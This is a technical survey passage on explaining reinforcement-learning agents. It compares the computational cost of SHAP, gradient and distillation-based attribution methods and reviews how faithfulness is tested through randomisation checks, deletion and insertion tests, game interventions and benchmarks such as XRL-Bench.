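Integrated gradients took more than nine times as long as GradientSHAP on the graphics processor and twelve times as long on the ordinary processors. Most of this difference comes from the settings. Guo and colleagues computed integrated gradients at 50 points along the line from baseline to scan but used only 5 random draws for GradientSHAP, so integrated gradients required ten times as many gradient evaluations. With 50 draws, GradientSHAP would probably have taken about as long.

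GradientSHAP used less computation, which may have reduced the quality of its explanations. In a test with artificially enlarged brain cavities, integrated gradients located the enlarged region better than GradientSHAP did. GradientSHAP averaged five random draws, which gives a noisy result, so the difference may be due more to the number of draws than to the methods.

The fastest times are less reliable. Input × Gradient computes the plain gradient and then multiplies it by the input, yet it took about half as long as the plain gradient alone, possibly because the plain gradient ran first and its time included some start-up work. A benchmark for a controller should therefore discard the first few runs and report the number of points, draws, coalitions and background observations alongside the times.

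### Training a policy with cleaner gradients

Someone who expects to explain many decisions can also do most of the computation in advance. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) train a new policy whose plain gradients are easier to read. Their method, DIGR, uses distillation, training one network (the student) to copy the outputs of another (the teacher).

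The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a policy in the usual way. This is the teacher.
2. Record states that the teacher visits, and compute a perturbation saliency map for each by blurring the image around one pixel at a time.
3. Create a student with random weights.
4. Train the student to give the same action probabilities as the teacher, while penalising its gradients wherever the teacher's blur map has a low score.

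The loss that the student minimises is

L = average of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[Pᵢ ≤ λ] · Gᵢ + α · average of KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student).

Pᵢ is the teacher's blur score for pixel i, and Gᵢ is the student's gradient score. The method divides each by the largest value in its map, so both lie between 0 and 1. The bracket equals 1 if Pᵢ is at most λ, which was 0.1 in the experiments, and 0 otherwise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and α weights that term. Because Gᵢ is relative to the largest gradient in the map, shrinking all the student's gradients equally doesn't reduce the penalty. To reduce it, the student has to concentrate its gradients on the pixels with high blur scores.

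Before scaling, the gradient score inside the loss is |Σₐ π(a) ∂π(a)/∂xᵢ|, which is the absolute value of the derivative of half the sum of the squared action probabilities. That sum measures how concentrated the probabilities are. If an agent chooses left or right with probability 0.5 each, and a pixel shifts probability from left to right, the two terms cancel and the pixel scores zero even though it affects the action. The penalty therefore acts on what makes the agent more or less decided, which is related to what determines its choice of action but not the same.

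Xing and colleagues tested DIGR on Breakout, simulated motorway driving and a small grid game. The students performed about as well as their teachers. In the driving task, a blur map took 0.97 seconds on a graphics processor and a plain gradient took 0.0021 seconds, which is about 460 times faster. The camera delivered an image every 0.05 seconds, so about 19 new images arrived while the computer worked on one blur map. KernelSHAP on pixels needs much more computation than blurring and would have fallen further behind. A journal version, *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation and selective input gradient regularization* (2023), adds a decision-tree policy to the timing comparison and finds that explaining an action with the tree is also faster than with a blur map.

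The team collected 10,000 states of the grid game to measure the quality of the maps. They labelled the agent and the green object as important and the empty squares as unimportant, and left out the walls and the other objects. They then used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one.

| Policy and method | AUC |
|---|---|
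| Teacher, Grad-CAM | 0.686 |
| Teacher, plain gradient | 0.840 |
| Teacher, SARFA | 0.895 |
| Teacher, integrated gradients | 0.900 |
| Teacher, blur maps | 0.989 |
| Teacher, guided backpropagation | 0.993 |
| DIGR student, plain gradient | 0.997 |

DIGR raised the plain gradient's score from 0.840 to 0.997. But guided backpropagation reached 0.993 on the original policy with a single backward pass and no retraining, so DIGR's gain over the best low-compute alternative was only 0.004. DIGR's maps do have the advantage of being true derivatives of the network, unlike those from guided backpropagation.

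The test's design also favours DIGR. Most empty squares get low blur scores because they are plain black, and blurring a plain area leaves it unchanged. The training then penalises gradients in the same places that the test counts as errors. The labels describe what a person expects the agent to use, so the AUC measures plausibility.

Adversarial attacks, which make small changes to the image to change the agent's action, provide better evidence that the networks had really changed. In the grid game and the driving task, the students withstood four kinds of attack much better than the teachers. Students trained by distillation alone were only slightly more robust than the teachers, so most of the improvement came from the gradient penalty.

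DIGR's maps explain the student, so they describe the policy in use only if an operator replaces the teacher with the student. If the teacher stays in control, the maps describe a different network that acts similarly in familiar states but may respond to other features. DIGR also doesn't replace SHAP, because its penalty removes gradients from unimportant pixels but does not turn the remaining ones into contributions that add up to a change in the output. Xing and colleagues suggest that other attributions, such as maps drawn by experts, could replace the blur maps. SHAP scores would presumably work too, but the loss would use them only to decide which pixels to penalise.

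### Training a network to predict Shapley values

An amortised explainer is a separate network trained on many states to predict the attributions without changing the policy. After training, each explanation takes only a forward pass.

FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this for ordinary prediction models. Beechey and Şimşek describe its loss as

L(θ) = average of [ v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ(x; θ) over the features i in C ]²,

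where θ stands for the explainer's weights and φ̂ᵢ is its prediction for feature i. The average runs over observations x and over random coalitions C, drawn with the weights that KernelSHAP uses. KernelSHAP solves this least-squares problem afresh for each observation. FastSHAP trains one network to solve it for all of them. Afterwards it divides any difference between the sum of the scores and the required total equally among the features.

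Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, extends this to SVERL's explanations of behaviour, outcome and prediction. For behaviour it trains two networks. One, which learns the characteristic function, receives a state with the unknown features replaced by a placeholder value, and minimises

L(β) = average of [ π(s, a) − π̂(s, a | C; β) ]².

This loss can't reach zero because states that share the known features may have different action probabilities. The network minimizes it by predicting their average, which is the value SVERL requires. A placeholder is safe in this network because, unlike the policy, it is trained on inputs that contain the placeholder. The second network then learns the Shapley values using FastSHAP's loss, with the first network supplying v(C).

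Outcome explanations need a third network, which estimates the agent's return when features are missing. Estimating this separately for every state and coalition would be impractical, so the network takes both as extra inputs and learns all the cases together. In the largest tests, it trained for as many updates as the agent, so explaining outcomes took about as much computation as learning the task again.

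Beechey and Şimşek checked accuracy on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to compute exact values. The networks for the behaviour and outcome characteristic functions and for the outcome Shapley values all reached a mean squared error below 0.01. For the Shapley values, this means a typical error of less than 0.1 points of return, in a game where returns range from −2 to 1. That is small compared with the difference between winning and losing, but it could hide a feature with a small score. A network trained on another network's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values, so errors accumulated from stage to stage.

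They also trained the explainers on versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. To explain behaviour, the characteristic network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the Shapley network 0.71 to 0.78 million, with no clear increase from the smallest version to the largest. But in a separate test on grids of different sizes, the number of updates grew with the number of states and depended little on the number of features. The Mastermind agents may visit too small a share of the possible states for the total number of states to affect the number of updates.

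Nobody can compute the exact values in the large games, so convergence does not show that the estimates are accurate. Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low loss for the Shapley network means only that it fits the characteristic network's estimates. For outcomes, the final loss rose from 0.16 with 24 features to 0.76 with 36. Returns span a wider range in the longer games, which explains some of the increase but probably not all of it.

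A variant of the method omits the characteristic network. In place of v(C) in the loss, it uses the policy's output at one stored state that shares the known features. This estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small Mastermind game, the variant roughly halved the total number of updates and was as accurate as training on exact values. It saved little when explaining outcomes, where the return network accounts for most of the computation.

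The variant depends on finding stored states with exactly the same known features. Mastermind has a few letters and clues, so matches are common. Ant is a robot with continuous joint angles, so two of its states almost never match exactly, and explaining Ant would require a different way to sample. Beechey and Şimşek say continuous states remain difficult for the whole method because stored experience covers them sparsely.

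An explainer also goes out of date when the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek trained a policy and its explainers side by side on the small game. With one or two explainer updates per policy update, the explainers' errors rose sharply while the agent was improving fast, but with 10 or 50 they stayed fairly low. When new data are hard to collect, the explainers can learn from states that earlier versions of the policy visited, with extra weight on actions that the current policy would choose. In the small game, this was more accurate than using the old data unweighted but less accurate than using new data.

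The study did not record running times or compare FastSVERL with KernelSHAP or gradients. A comparison with KernelSHAP would have to account for the fact that FastSVERL estimates conditional Shapley values, while KernelSHAP estimates marginal ones.

### When training in advance pays off

Training in advance saves computation once the number of explanations exceeds

break-even number = training cost / (old cost per explanation − new cost per explanation).

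DIGR's driving task used 2,500 blur maps, which would take about 40 minutes to compute at 0.97 seconds each. The paper does not report how long the student took to train, but if training took two hours, the total setup time would be 9,625 seconds. Each later map saves 0.968 seconds, so the method would make up for this setup time after about 9,900 maps, or roughly eight minutes of driving at 20 images per second.

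That calculation applies to explaining recorded drives. A driver or safety monitor that needs each map before the next image arrives cannot use blur maps, however few it needs, because each one takes too long to compute.

FastSVERL's compute has to be estimated in forward passes. In the Mastermind game with 24 features, close to Ant's 27, the two behaviour networks needed 1.83 million updates in total. If each update processes 100 states, each state takes as much compute as 3 forward passes, and all the networks are the same size, training takes about 550 million passes. KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions and 5 background observations uses 10,000 passes per explanation, so FastSVERL uses less compute overall only after about 55,000 explanations. With 100 background observations, that number falls to about 2,700.

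A controller that explains one decision every five seconds would reach 55,000 explanations in just over three days and 2,700 in under four hours. KernelSHAP is the better choice for an engineer who wants to examine 50 unusual decisions. If the company retrains the policy every night, the explainer has to be retrained each time too. An explainer that takes three days to save as much computation as its training used would then never do so, unless a short update were enough to adapt it to the new policy.

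An amortised explainer uses about as much compute per explanation as a plain gradient, so it never makes up for the compute used to train it. The only reason to train one is to get Shapley values, so the extra compute is justified only for questions that a gradient cannot answer.

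## How explanation quality is tested, and what the tests found

Extra computation is justified only if it produces a better explanation. Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a trained policy, so researchers change the network, the observation or the game and check whether the scores are consistent with the results.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What they measure | What counts as failure |
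|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter randomisation | the network's learned weights | how far the scores change | the scores stay much the same |
| Deletion | features, removed from the highest score down | the network's output | the output moves slowly |
| Insertion | features, restored from the highest score down | the network's output | the output recovers slowly |
| Intervention on the game | objects or displays in the game | saliency and play | a claim based on the map does not hold |
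| Comparison with return | one sensor, fixed for whole episodes | the return | high-scoring sensors matter no more than others |

Most of these tests began with image classifiers. The main results for reinforcement learning below date from 2019 to 2024.

### Randomising the network

If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

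1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by the rank correlation between their pixels.

A companion test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Agents learn from rewards and have no labels to shuffle, so studies of agents use the first test.

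Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter with no trained network. Rosynski and colleagues rejected this finding about guided backpropagation for their Atari agents without repeating the test.

Plain gradients can also show edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3-by-3 filter followed by ReLU units. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near an edge. An untrained network of this kind therefore produces a map that traces the objects in the picture.

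Input × Gradient and integrated gradients gave mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input, which randomising the network doesn't change.

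SHAP values also depend on the input, which randomising the policy's weights leaves unchanged. For a linear policy, each SHAP value is wᵢ(xᵢ − b̄ᵢ), the weight multiplied by the reading's distance from its background mean. A reading far from its usual value therefore tends to get a large score whatever the weights are. Suppose the weights and distances are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. Over many features, the logarithms of the absolute SHAP values before and after randomisation then have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 0 for gradients. These SHAP values are exact, so a study that compared absolute scores in this way would rank gradients above SHAP for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

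*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepSHAP maps for an image classifier change when the classifier's weights are randomised. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a method that turned the weights into random noise would also pass the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore describes randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient.

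### Criticism of the randomisation test

A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit is blank apart from the digit. A random network will therefore respond to the digit, and a trained network should rely on it too, so the two networks' saliency maps can look alike even if the method works properly.

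They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the one a random network would produce. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

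Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. Their examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but a user who has only the map still cannot tell whether it does so for a given task. Atari games seem closer to the digits than to the paired photographs, because a few bright objects move over a black background and even an untrained network will respond mainly to them.

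Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to an image classifier alongside other checks, citing problems with randomising from the output layer downwards, which *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) examines. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a 2024 revision that makes the results more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of each input.

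### Randomising an Atari agent

Huber and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared in a journal in 2022, compared five perturbation methods on deep Q-networks for Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. None of the five was a plain gradient or a SHAP method:

- **Occlusion Sensitivity** covers one small square at a time with a plain colour.
- **Noise Sensitivity** is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
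- **SARFA** is Puri and colleagues' method for isolating the effect on one action.
- **RISE** hides many random parts of the frame at once and averages the outputs for which a pixel was visible.
- **LIME** hides random combinations of segments and fits a linear model to the outputs.

LIME is the closest to KernelSHAP, but it weights the combinations differently, so its results do not carry over to SHAP.

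Huber and colleagues randomised each network layer by layer from the output down and compared the maps for 1,000 states of each game. Most methods clearly depended on the learned weights. Of the three similarity measures, LIME did poorly on the one that compares edges. They attribute this to the fixed outlines of LIME's segments, which appear in every map of the same frame.

Noise Sensitivity had a more serious problem, because its maps changed relatively little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which turns the network's internal signals into Q-values. The formula helps explain why. Blurring a spot changes the last hidden layer by Δh, and the score is half the sum of the squared changes in all the Q-values. If the output weights are random, that sum is on average proportional to the squared length of Δh, so a spot that strongly disturbs the hidden layer keeps a high score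 whether or not it affects the choice of action. When the researchers measured only the chosen action's Q-value, the maps depended far more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference.

Huber and colleagues judge most of their results comparable to those of the best gradient methods in the 2018 study. The two studies used different networks and images, so this does not establish that perturbation maps and gradients are equally faithful for the same agent.

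### Deleting and inserting features

Randomisation tests whether scores depend on the network, but not whether the highest-scoring features affect the output most. Deletion and insertion test the latter directly. In the compressor example, with pressure at 5 bar and demand at 12, deleting a reading means setting it to its typical value. Deleting pressure first lowers the speed from 100 to 60, and then deleting demand lowers it to 50. Deleting demand first leaves the speed at 100, and then deleting pressure lowers it to 50. The speed drops sooner when pressure is deleted first, which indicates that pressure should rank highest.

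Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because they considered deletion too similar to the way perturbation methods create their maps. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Replace the whole frame stack with black or with random noise.
2. Restore the 84 highest-scoring pixel positions, about 1.2 per cent of the frame.
3. Run the network and record the output for the action that the map explains.
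4. Repeat until the frame is complete, and compute the area under the curve of recorded outputs.

The test used two outputs: the Q-value divided by its value for the original frame, and an estimate of the advantage, calculated as the action's Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. The table gives the mean areas for Pac-Man, where higher is better. The last row uses random scores in place of a map.

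| Method | Q-value, black start | Q-value, noise start | Advantage, black start | Advantage, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black squares | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

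With black squares, occlusion scored best on the black test and below random on the noise test. Changing the squares to grey reversed both results. Grey squares probably suited the noise test because the noise was uniform between black and white, so its average was mid-grey. The same reversal occurred on Frostbite. RISE depended least on the starting frame, but it scored well below the best method in each column.

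Which method did better also depended on the output being explained. Occlusion was better at finding pixels that affect the Q-value, and SARFA was better at finding those that affect the preference for one action. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the displayed score, although the other methods' maps regularly did. The score indicates how well the game is going but is little help in choosing where to move next, so a value map should include it and an action map perhaps should not.

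Breakout was an exception, where LIME scored best on most measures. The results also varied widely between states: occlusion's average of 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2. A method with a good average can therefore still produce a poor map for a particular frame.

The team tried 4,918 combinations of settings on 10 states and picked those with good insertion results, excluding any that took more than three seconds per map. Occlusion with single-pixel squares reached 6.76 on the combined tuning score but took 10.94 seconds, so the final comparison used 2-by-2 squares, which reached 2.33 in 2.80 seconds. The ranking therefore compares the methods under a three-second limit, and a different limit might have changed it. Tuning on insertion also gives every method an advantage on that test that it might not have on others.

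### How a test can favour a method

If a deletion test replaces deleted features with values from SHAP's background data, each point on the deletion curve is a value of SHAP's characteristic function, v(C), where C is the set of features not yet deleted. SHAP averages over many such sets, which gives it an advantage in this test.

For example, with the compressor at 5 bar, SHAP scores pressure 45 and demand 5, so it ranks pressure first, as the deletion test requires. Both slopes are zero, so gradient saliency cannot rank the two inputs. But if the test changes pressure by only 0.1 bar, the speed stays at 100 per cent, as the zero gradient predicts, and SHAP's score of 45 looks like an error.

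The replacement value can reverse the ranking. Suppose a deletion test sets missing readings to zero. A pressure of zero keeps the motor at full speed, so deleting pressure changes nothing, while deleting demand lowers the speed to 80. Demand therefore appears more important. SHAP with the same zeros as its background gives the same ranking, with scores of −10 for pressure and +10 for demand. Despite this agreement, neither result would be useful to an engineer, because zero pressure is a poor baseline for this controller.

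Tests that remove features one at a time can also disagree with tests that remove them together. An example is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), where removing a feature means setting it to zero. Removing either feature alone leaves f at 1, which is consistent with the gradient of (0, 0). Removing both lowers f from 1 to 0, and the SHAP values relative to zero, (1/2, 1/2), add up to that drop.

| Change | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by the gradient | Fall predicted by SHAP |
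|---|---|---|---|
| Set x₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set x₂ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set both to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting either feature alone leaves the output at 1, which favours the gradient, while deleting both lowers it to 0, which favours SHAP. No pair of additive scores can match all three results, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 1. A deletion curve cannot distinguish between the methods here, because the output goes from 1 to 1 to 0 whichever feature is deleted first.

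*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attribution methods on a language model, and the results depended on whether the methods had to predict the size or the direction of effects. The study scored 116 features inside the model, found with a sparse autoencoder, and then altered them to measure the effects. With a linear probe, a simple model that reads the features, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the size of the effects moderately well (correlation 0.256) but not their direction (−0.054, not significant). The probe's weights, which are its gradient, predicted direction with a correlation of 0.410. With a small neural network as the probe, SHAP and integrated gradients again scored almost the same on size, at 0.279 and 0.278.

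This fits the linear case, where a SHAP value and the slope can differ in sign. The features belong to a language model, so the numbers are only weak evidence of how large the effects would be for a controller.

### Impossible observations

Deleting part of an observation usually creates one the agent never saw in training. A partly restored Atari frame may show a ball without a paddle, or a patch of noise where a wall should be. If the output changes, the missing object may have mattered, or the network may be responding to an unfamiliar image.

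Huber and colleagues found that some of their agents gave a higher value to a completely black or noisy screen than to the real frame. In these cases, rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 turned the curve upside down and made the results much less stable, so the researchers dropped that scaling.

Sensor readings have the same problem, though it is harder to see. If a test fixes a robot's joint angle at its average while the joint's speed keeps changing, the readings describe an impossible motion. KernelSHAP creates similar combinations when it mixes current and background readings. Testing with small changes is less likely to produce impossible inputs, but it cannot show what happens when a sensor fails completely.

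Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change to a game. A distortion, such as blurring, alters pixels without altering the game. A semantics-preserving change, such as mirroring the whole Breakout screen, alters the game but keeps the relationship under study. A "fat-hand" change also alters something else that matters, such as the player's position. Only distortions produce a picture that no longer matches the game, and the researchers argue that a network's output for such pictures may not be meaningful.

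### Changing the game

To avoid distortions, Atrey and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments in Toybox, a version of Atari games in which a researcher can edit the score or the position of each object, and the program redraws the screen to match. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. They tested three claims using plain gradients, perturbation maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

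The first claim was that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels through the bricks. Besides mirroring the wall, the team moved it sideways in steps. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient wherever it was. Instead, its saliency weakened as the bricks moved left and strengthened as they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. The tunnel's high saliency seems to have depended partly on its position.

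The second claim was that the Amidar agent uses the displayed score to navigate. The score was often as salient as the player's figure. The team changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. If saliency reflected how the agent used the score, larger changes in saliency should have accompanied larger changes in reward. The table gives the correlations between the two.

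| Displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 at intervals | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number at intervals | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All the changes reduced the reward to some degree, so the score display did affect play. But saliency changed over time much as it did in the normal game, and viewers could not have told from it which change would reduce the reward most. Gradients had the highest correlations, but even 0.286 corresponds to only 8 per cent of the variation in reward. Some of that correlation may come from the analysis, because when an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps and froze its reward, which could make saliency and reward correlate.

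The third claim was that the agent notices enemies when they are close. In 1,000 frames of normal play, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency on the object maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. Perturbation maps fitted the claim slightly better. Their correlations were between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearer enemies tended to score a little higher. When the team moved the enemies, the relationship disappeared or became inconsistent. For plain gradients, the published table lists a slope, a correlation and a p-value of exactly zero for every moved enemy. An ordinary regression would not produce that combination, so the zeros may reflect a lack of variation in the data or an error in the table, and they are poor evidence that distance has no effect on gradients.

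None of the three claims held up as stated. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by experiment. They suggest that each hypothesis should name the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should follow. A claim in this form can be proved wrong, unlike an earlier Seaquest study's claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

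These experiments tested people's interpretations of maps more than the maps themselves. Huber and colleagues object that when a claim fails, either the map was unfaithful or the observer misread it, and the experiment can't show which. An agent may respond to particular pixels on the right of the screen without representing them as a tunnel, and a map that highlights those pixels would still be accurate.

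In 2025, the recolouring experiment in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* confirmed a narrower claim, that certain Breakout agents depended on the bricks. This is close to what an attribution measures, whereas saying that the agent aims at tunnels adds an intention, which pixel scores don't measure.

### Comparing SHAP importance with return

For sensor-based controllers, one can check whether the features with high SHAP values are also the ones the agent needs to succeed. Engelhardt and colleagues did this in 2024 with the six simulated agents from their study of background data. They first combined each sensor's SHAP values into one importance score:

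importance of sensor j = average over outputs a of ( mean |φⱼₐ| / σₐ ),

where φⱼₐ is the sensor's SHAP value for output a and σₐ is the standard deviation of that output. Dividing by σₐ prevents a motor with a wide range of commands from dominating the average. They then fixed one sensor at its mean value, ran the agent for 100 episodes, and recorded the average return. They repeated this for every sensor. If importance predicts how much the agent needs a sensor, the correlation with the remaining return should be strongly negative.

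| Agent | Sensors | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 83% |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

With so few sensors per agent, chance could produce a sizeable correlation, but a standard test finds every correlation except Hopper's significant at the 5 per cent level. SHAP importance is a useful guide for most of these agents. For Ant and HalfCheetah, though, it leaves about 70 per cent of the variation unexplained, and several sensors with low scores mattered more than sensors with high ones.

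Hopper is a one-legged robot that falls over easily. Holding any one of its sensor readings constant drastically reduced the return, whatever the sensor's importance score. To find out whether the task requires every sensor, the researchers trained new agents, each without one of the sensors. Most reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent. The exceptions were the agents without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's angular speed. The original agent therefore relied on every sensor, although a new agent could usually learn the task with one missing.

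Videos of the worst cases suggest why SHAP importance correlates weakly with return in fragile environments. When a sensor with a low score proved essential, the robot usually fell over or entered a state that ended the episode. A sensor may change the motor commands only slightly and still prevent a fall. SHAP measures the change in the command, so it gives such a sensor a low score. The weak correlation therefore does not prove the SHAP values wrong, because they explain behaviour rather than outcomes, a distinction that Beechey and colleagues formalised.

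Average returns can also hide how an agent fails. Without the angle of its front tip, the Swimmer had either very good or very bad episodes. It could still observe the tip's angular speed, but that is zero at both ends of each stroke, so the agent had to guess which side the tip was on. It swam normally if it guessed right and came to a standstill if it didn't.

The researchers held one sensor fixed at a time, but they report that hiding several sensors that each had a small effect often caused a complete breakdown. Shapley values take such combinations into account, as in the example of the two alarms, so a test that hides only one sensor doesn't measure this strength of SHAP.

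Engelhardt and colleagues did not compare SHAP with any gradient method. For a linear policy, gradients combined with recorded data would give the same importance scores as SHAP, and therefore the same correlation, with far less computation. The agents were not linear, but without this comparison the experiment cannot show whether SHAP's extra computation improved the prediction.

An engineer with a simulator may not need gradient saliency or SHAP, because they can hold one sensor reading fixed at a time and measure the effect on return directly. For Ant, testing each of 27 sensors for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps takes at most 2.7 million runs of the policy, plus the simulator's own computing time. KernelSHAP takes 2 billion runs with 1,000 background observations, 1,000 explained states and an assumed 2,000 coalitions. Fixing sensor readings is less suitable for a real machine, where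 a failed episode could cause damage, and it does not explain individual actions.

### What people learn from the maps

A faithful map may still be of little help to the person looking at it. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, using short videos of Pac-Man agents that had learned from different rewards and so played differently. Participants were split into four groups. Two groups watched moments that an algorithm had selected because the choice of action mattered most there, and the other two watched randomly selected moments. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps laid over the video. The maps came from a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, so the study tested neither plain gradients nor SHAP.

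Participants described what an agent was doing and which information it used, and they compared agents to decide which one to rely on. Those who watched important moments understood the agents clearly better. Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve performance in most cases. There was some evidence that the maps helped people identify what information an agent relied on, which is what attributions most directly show.

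By contrast, the chess players in Puri and colleagues' study solved many more puzzles with SARFA's maps. Those maps marked a few pieces in a still position, and the players had a definite problem to solve. The Pac-Man viewers had the much harder task of inferring a strategy from a moving map. In their later benchmark, Huber and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps alone may not suit end users as a final explanation. They still consider faithfulness essential because other explanation systems use the maps as components, and the people who rely on those systems may never look at the maps.

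## Comparisons on the same agents, from games to industry

When researchers run several attribution methods on the same trained agent, differences between their scores cannot come from the game, the network or the number of features. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared seven methods this way on six games. They work for the games company NetEase and proposed one of the methods, TabularSHAP.

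### Seven methods on six games

The simplest game is Cart Pole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and receives 4 inputs. Lunar Lander has 8 inputs and Flappy Bird has 12. Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game, has 520 inputs and 52 actions. In Breakout and Pong, the agent receives an 84-by-84-pixel image with three values per pixel. The researchers trained one agent per game. Five of the agents are deep Q-networks, and the basketball agent is an actor-critic, which learns a policy and a value estimate together.

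Three of the methods work backwards through the network: DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients. Three others alter the input: LIME, SARFA and the perturbation saliency of Greydanus and colleagues. TabularSHAP takes a different route:

1. Record the states the agent meets and the actions it takes.
2. Train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the action from the state.
3. Compute SHAP values for the trees with TreeSHAP, which uses the branching structure of trees to avoid sampling coalitions.

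The scores therefore explain the trees rather than the network. If two inputs always move together, the trees may split on one while the network relies on the other. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often the trees choose the same action as the network, and a user would need to know at least that before trusting the trees as a substitute.

The benchmark leaves out plain gradients and KernelSHAP, the methods that need the least and the most computation, but it compares methods related to each.

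Four measures test faithfulness, which the researchers call fidelity. Each uses the k features with the highest or lowest scores.

| Measure | Change to the state | Measurement | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | set the k highest-scoring features to zero | share of states in which the agent keeps its action | low |
| AUM | set the k lowest-scoring features to zero | share of states in which the agent keeps its action | high |
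| PGI | add a little noise to the k highest-scoring features | change in the output for the chosen action | high |
| PGU | add a little noise to the k lowest-scoring features | change in the output for the chosen action | low |

The researchers repeated each test for every k (every tenth k for images) and took the area under the resulting curve. A fifth measure, relative input stability, compares the explanation e of a state x with the explanation e′ of a nearby state x′:

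instability = the largest value of ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / ‖(x − x′)/x‖ among the nearby states.

A lower limit on the denominator prevents division by zero. The table gives the results for Lunar Lander.

| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.26 | 4.90 | 2.65 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.99 | 4.32 | 2.62 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 5.96 | 4.32 | 3.13 |
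| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.93 | 4.38 | 2.80 |
| LIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.18 | 3.76 | 2.87 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.85 | 5.53 | 4.88 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.95 | 5.17 | 6.41 |

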